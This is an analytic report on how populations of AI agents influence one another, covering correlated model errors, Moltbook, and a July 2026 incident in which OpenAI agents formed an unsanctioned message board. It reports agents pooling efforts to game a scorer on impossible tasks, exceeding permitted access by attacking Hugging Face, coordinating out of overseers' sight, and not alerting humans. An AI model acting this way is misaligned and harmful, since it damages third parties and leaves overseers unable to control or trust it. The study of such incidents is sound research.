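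The donor game is harder to interpret. Suppose agents in one generation give away 40% of their resources on average, the survivors average 45%, and the new agents who read the survivors' strategies average 51%. The next generation, half survivors and half new agents, averages 48%. Selection accounts for 5 points of the 8-point increase, because the average would have reached 45% if the new agents had matched the survivors. The other 3 points come from the new agents giving more than the survivors they learned from. Vallinder and Hughes suspected something like this in Claude populations. If new agents gave 51% even without reading any advice, they would be rediscovering generosity rather than inheriting it.

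*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) compares markets that pay agents with a neutral version that has no payments. Twenty Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents, which differed only in their prompts, earned 100 units for each answer to an arithmetic problem. One market fined them for wrong answers, and another charged them one unit per token. When an agent went bankrupt, the system replaced its prompt with a rewritten copy of a successful agent's prompt. In the neutral version, the system removed two agents at random each round and copied others at random.

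Accuracy started at 37% in both markets. After 25 rounds, it had risen to 94% in the market with fines. It had fallen to 10% in the market that charged for tokens, because agents that wrote out their working went bankrupt. A typical agent there initially used 309 tokens per answer, so it lost 209 units each time and would have used up its starting balance of 1,000 on its fifth answer. The agents didn't know the payment rules and received no feedback, so they couldn't have worked out the best strategy themselves.

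Accuracy also rose from 38% to 67% in the neutral version. This could be chance, since there were only ten runs, or the model may tend to make prompts more careful whenever it rewrites them. If so, rewriting could account for about half of the improvement in the market with fines. Without the neutral version, all of that improvement would have looked like the result of selection.

Family trees can mislead in a similar way. In eight of ten runs of the market that charged for tokens, every surviving agent descended from one founder. But even in the neutral version, only about seven of the 20 founders still had descendants at the end. A prompt can therefore become common by luck, so Pilgrim and colleagues had to compare the two versions to tell that selection had reduced the number of surviving family lines.

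Outside a laboratory, investigators cannot rerun history with random survival, so they have to rely on records and arbitrary details. Suppose 80% of isolated instances decide on their own to run tests before accepting a correction, while 1% use a particular odd phrase in their notes. If copying always reproduces both, finding the testing habit in a later agent multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.25, while finding the phrase multiplies them by 100. Investigators need to measure those rates on the model in question, because a phrase that looks odd to a person may be one the model often produces.

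## Whether influence makes many agents behave as one

For some purposes, a thousand agents that behave alike should be counted as one. If a thousand copies of a model all miss the same fault, a company that used them as separate reviewers has in effect used one reviewer. But those copies may have no common plan and may not know that the others exist. A group can therefore contain far fewer independent opinions than agents.

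### How many independent agents a group is worth

Suppose each worker in the billing project estimates how many invoices the new software will get wrong. The estimates are right on average, each worker's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two workers have correlation ρ. The sum of n errors then has variance nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ², and dividing by n² gives the variance of the group's average:

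σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

If m workers made completely independent errors, the variance of their average would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent agents:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

A thousand workers with ρ = 0.1 are therefore worth about ten independent ones. The effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, however many workers the company adds.

| Correlation between errors | 10 agents are worth | 1,000 agents are worth | Upper limit |
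|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.77 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Herding reduces a group's accuracy by giving a few agents too much weight. Here every worker has equal weight and none has heard from the others, but the group still loses most of the benefit of its size.

Using different models helps more than adding copies of the same one. Suppose the errors of two copies of one model have a correlation of 0.9, while the errors of two different models have a correlation of 0.5. A thousand copies of one model are then equivalent to 1.11 independent agents, but one copy of each of two different models is equivalent to 1.33.

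### How often models make the same mistakes

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured such correlations for forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. They ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77, so the three models together were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. The average was 0.78 after removing questions whose answers may have leaked into the models' training data. The paper cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, which would make three human forecasters worth 1.9 to 2.5 independent ones.

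The comparison with people comes from separate research, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. Models can also have highly correlated errors without sharing a flaw. Two forecasters who give every coin toss a 50% chance of heads have perfectly correlated errors, because they are both off by the same amount on each toss. The formula correctly implies that the second forecaster adds nothing, but neither has made a mistake that a better forecaster would avoid.

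*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids some of this problem by counting how often two models choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. With four options, models that chose at random among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models agreed substantially more often when they shared a developer or a base architecture, and when they were individually more accurate. Accurate models may agree more simply because they tend to choose the wrong answer closest to the right one. Even so, a company can't assume that replacing its models with better ones will make their answers more independent.

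Models also resemble one another when there is no right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a product description. They converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. For 79% of model-request pairs, the model's own responses had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same motto word for word.

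Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these numbers lack a suitable baseline. Jiang and colleagues gave a reference figure of 0.1 to 0.2 for responses to unrelated requests, but any two answers to the same request will share a topic and some vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and found that 20% to 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8. Pairs from the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but nobody has measured how similar people's answers to the same requests would be.

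They also checked the original study's best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two main clusters of answers, one with time as a river and the other with time as a weaver. Of 750 responses from 15 newer models, 80.5% mentioned a river and 13.6% a weaver, and many rarer images also appeared. The answers were concentrated, but the description of two clusters was wrong. Two responses picked at random from these would both mention a river about 65% of the time, although no model had seen another's answer.

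### Separating shared origins from mutual influence

Agents can behave alike because they share weights, because their models learned from similar data, or because they influence one another while they work. Similar data can include text written by other models, and subliminal learning may pass on traits that nobody can see in that text. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data and model-written text may have caused the similarity they found, but they couldn't test this because developers keep their training details private.

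An experiment can estimate how much each cause contributes by adding them one at a time. Suppose isolated instances of different models choose the same plan 50% of the time, isolated copies of one model do so 70% of the time, and copies that exchange messages do so 85% of the time. Sharing weights then adds 20 points and communication adds 15. The first 50 points come from similar training data or from the task itself, since one plan may be obviously best. Here, if a developer blocked all messages, the copies would still agree 70% of the time.

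*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) tests for mutual influence more directly. Teams of three AI agents could cheat on a task, and a fourth agent either stayed silent, set an honest example or set a deviant one. In 60 teams that mixed different models, 60.0% of agents cheated when the fourth agent stayed silent, 65.0% when it set an honest example and 71.7% when it set a deviant one. If each condition had the same number of teams, about seven more agents out of 60 cheated after a deviant example than after silence.

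The effect also depended on timing. The peer made no difference to the three models that cheated most, mainly because it tended to post too late. GPT agents never read its message, because they submitted their work as soon as their tests passed. The peer did change the behaviour of models that were still deciding. The three ordinary team members had little chance to influence one another, because they rarely posted. DeepSeek agents cheated in 30 of 46 cases when they had read a teammate's post and in 15 of 25 when they hadn't, which is not a clear difference. In this experiment, a model's own disposition often mattered more than the influence of other agents.

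### What agents did on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, seemed to show influence on a much larger scale. Agents there wrote manifestos against humanity and founded a religion about crustaceans, and screenshots of their posts spread around the world.

Li (2026) argues in *The Moltbook Illusion* that people were behind most of these episodes. The standard software for Moltbook agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so an agent that runs unattended should post fairly regularly. Li measured regularity by dividing the standard deviation of the time between an account's posts by the average time between them. An agent that posts every four hours, give or take one hour, scores 0.25, while one whose owner often prompts it at irregular times might score 2. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li treats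 the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous, the 54.8% that scored above 1 as under human influence, and the rest as ambiguous.

After a 44-hour shutdown, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Accounts with irregular timing made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours, compared with 36.9% overall. This suggests that irregular accounts had more attentive owners, but it doesn't prove that the owners dictated the posts. An unattended agent could also post irregularly if it wrote only in response to certain content. Promotional language and other signs of human involvement in the posts showed no relationship with timing. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) concludes that public records alone can't show how much of the activity came from human prompting.

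Li's other evidence is harder to dismiss. None of the six viral episodes Li traced began with a clearly autonomous account. At one point, four accounts produced about a third of all comments. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) reports that one account made 6,384 posts in 15 days, or about one every three and a half minutes. That pace suggests automation, but the researchers did not verify that every account belonged to an AI agent. An owner can also direct an automated account through its standing instructions, without prompting each post.

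The accounts seem to have had little effect on one another, whoever was directing them. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. The later posts were no closer in meaning to the post it had commented on, after allowing for changes in what everyone was discussing. Agents also didn't move towards the kinds of posts that had earned them the most votes, and the results looked almost the same when the researchers shuffled the votes at random. No lasting leaders emerged, as the most influential accounts changed from day to day.

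These tests would detect a gradual change in what an agent writes about, but could miss one agent adopting a particular trick from another. An agent also can't learn much from what it reads unless it has some way to remember it, and researchers disagree about whether Moltbook's agents did. Li, Li and Zhou list memory among the platform's features, while Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, say the agents didn't appear to have a lasting record of their own experiences.

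Li, Han and colleagues found that, over 100 days, posts still grew significantly more alike in 12 of the 42 forums they studied closely and less alike in eight, while vocabularies in different forums drifted apart. Long-standing members hardly changed how they wrote. Newcomers tended to join forums that already suited them, and members who fitted in stayed active for longer. Suppose a forum has five agents that write about cryptocurrency and five that write poems. If three poets leave and three cryptocurrency enthusiasts arrive, the forum goes from 50% to 80% cryptocurrency without any agent changing what it writes about. Someone who looked only at the forum's average could mistake this for persuasion.

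### How a shared aim spread in July 2026

Agents influenced one another much more in an incident at OpenAI that July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found and used an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

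The test's designers had mistakenly given many of the agents tasks that were impossible by the permitted method. This led the agents to share the aim of getting a passing score anyway. They also shared the belief that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and reject a false solution. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI was running no such check. More than a thousand agents reading one another's messages therefore failed to correct a mistake about what they most wanted to understand, so the effective number of independent agents on this question was probably close to one.

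The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the search for information about the scorer. Early on 11 July, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part. After one agent reported a promising result and another confirmed it, participation rose to over 90% within hours. An AI classifier found that, of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 had expressed interest in the scorer, 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers (an agent could have several motives). So most may have joined because the result made the attack look useful, rather than because many others had joined. This still counts as influence, because they learned of the result through the board.

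The agents also divided the work. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, which became a coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active, and recipients often passed parts of their work to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. Other agents led the attack itself and assigned members to specialised "lanes". Many newcomers joined a lane without considering whether it would help with their own task.

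Some agents agreed to experiments that could end their own run or ruin their task, so that others could learn from the results. One tried to postpone an experiment it had promised to carry out, but it seems to have agreed after another agent pressed it to keep its word because the result would "save hundreds". These sacrifices were often smaller than they look, because many of the volunteers believed they had already lost any chance of passing. Another agent had proposed one kind of risky experiment but cancelled its own attempt because it wanted to protect its score.

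### Who did not join

About 500 agents used the board without joining the attack, but many of them were not active when they could have joined. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part, some perhaps only briefly. That leaves at most about 50 that had the opportunity to join and did not.

Wijk and colleagues found one agent that refused outright because it judged the activity malicious, though they don't claim it was the only one. Another agent decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but kept using its stolen access. Many others recognised that the attack was outside their task but continued. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the records found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that tried to.

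Much remains uncertain about why the agents acted as they did. The investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. It made mistakes they were slow to notice, and instances of it had taken part in the attack. The investigators didn't have time to carefully check how the agents' motives had been classified. Their records covered slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. OpenAI could also remove non-public details from the published report.

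The investigators also couldn't separate the effect of the messages from that of a shared model. About 95% of the agents were instances of one internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. An OpenAI researcher said that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments so readily.

The history of one convention shows both causes. On 9 July, an agent created a personal mailbox on the board, which nobody used. About five hours later, another agent created one too, apparently without having seen the first. Later, a third agent looked at an existing mailbox and deliberately copied the idea. The first two cases probably show copies of a model reaching the same solution separately, while the third shows influence.

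### Whether any of these groups was one agent

A group is more likely to be one agent if its members share a goal that explains their choices, plan together, bring back members who depart from the plan, and continue as a group when individuals are replaced. Similar behaviour isn't as good a test, because two thermometers from the same faulty batch make identical errors without acting together, and a goalkeeper and a striker do very different things as part of one team.

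| Test | Moltbook | The message board in July |
|---|---|---|
| Shared goal | No common goal apparent; many owners with their own purposes | Yes, to obtain passing scores, though each agent also had its own task |
| Joint planning | Little sign of it across the site | Yes, with coordinators, assignments and lanes |
| Correction of defectors | Non-conforming members left sooner, but others didn't change | Partly, through vetoes, complaints and pressure to keep promises |
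| Persistence after replacement | Forums kept a distinct character as members changed | Partly, through handovers and inherited conventions |

Moltbook as a whole fails the first two tests. Its forums do better on the last, but this is weak evidence that they are single agents, since a restaurant whose regulars gradually change does better on it too. Some clusters of accounts may have acted as one because one person controlled them. Each such cluster would be one agent in the sense of having one principal.

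The July group is a much stronger case. Its members could restrain as well as encourage one another. One agent asked the group's permission to email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the first obeyed. When a teammate responsible for a shared file disappeared, another agent waited, announced that it would step in, and acted only after nobody objected. The absent agent returned and thanked it. But the rules often failed. Agents ignored requests to hold off and overwrote one another's work, and one gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan.

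The evidence on whether the group could outlast its members is also mixed. The board's founder successfully handed over its work, and a later wave of agents adopted the group's method of proving who had written a message. But early on 12 July, many agents stopped running at once, including all eleven that an AI classifier had ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. Something outside the group probably ended their runs. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, though this may also be because the search had produced little of what the agents were looking for. A group that depends so heavily on a few members has a weaker claim to an existence of its own than one that can replace them.

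It seems reasonable to call the July group a temporary agent made of agents. Its common aim helps predict what hundreds of its members did, including some who gained nothing. It resembled Ngo's coalitional agents in that its members kept their own tasks, but its agreements were loose and changed from hour to hour. It was not a unified agent, because its members held conflicting beliefs and sometimes worked against each other.

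A sceptic could reply that this was one model's disposition repeated 1,200 times, not a group agent. Copies with similar impossible tasks would look for similar ways to cheat, and a shared noticeboard would let them combine their efforts without making them a single agent. OpenAI's agents had used an earlier board in June. After OpenAI erased it, new agents created two more, and the agent that created one of them didn't know about the other. This suggests that the tendency to form such groups came from the model and its circumstances, and didn't need to pass from one group to the next.

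That reply explains why the group formed, but not everything the group did afterwards. An agent working alone gains nothing from an experiment that ends its run, because it won't be there to use the result. Hundreds of agents also did work because another agent had assigned it to them. A common disposition makes this easier, but agents still need messages to assign the work.

The instances had the same weights, but different information, budgets and chances of success. They had to introduce themselves, bargain over risks and persuade reluctant peers, and late in the incident they began signing messages because they couldn't be sure who had written them. These facts count against the view that the model was a single agent all along and the board merely connected its parts.

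Researchers could test these readings with a controlled experiment in a secure setting, giving the same impossible tasks to isolated copies of a model, to copies with a message board, and to a mixture of different models with a board. If the isolated copies tried much the same things, the fact that they share a model would explain most of the behaviour. If organised groups formed even among different models, communication and a common problem would be the better explanation.
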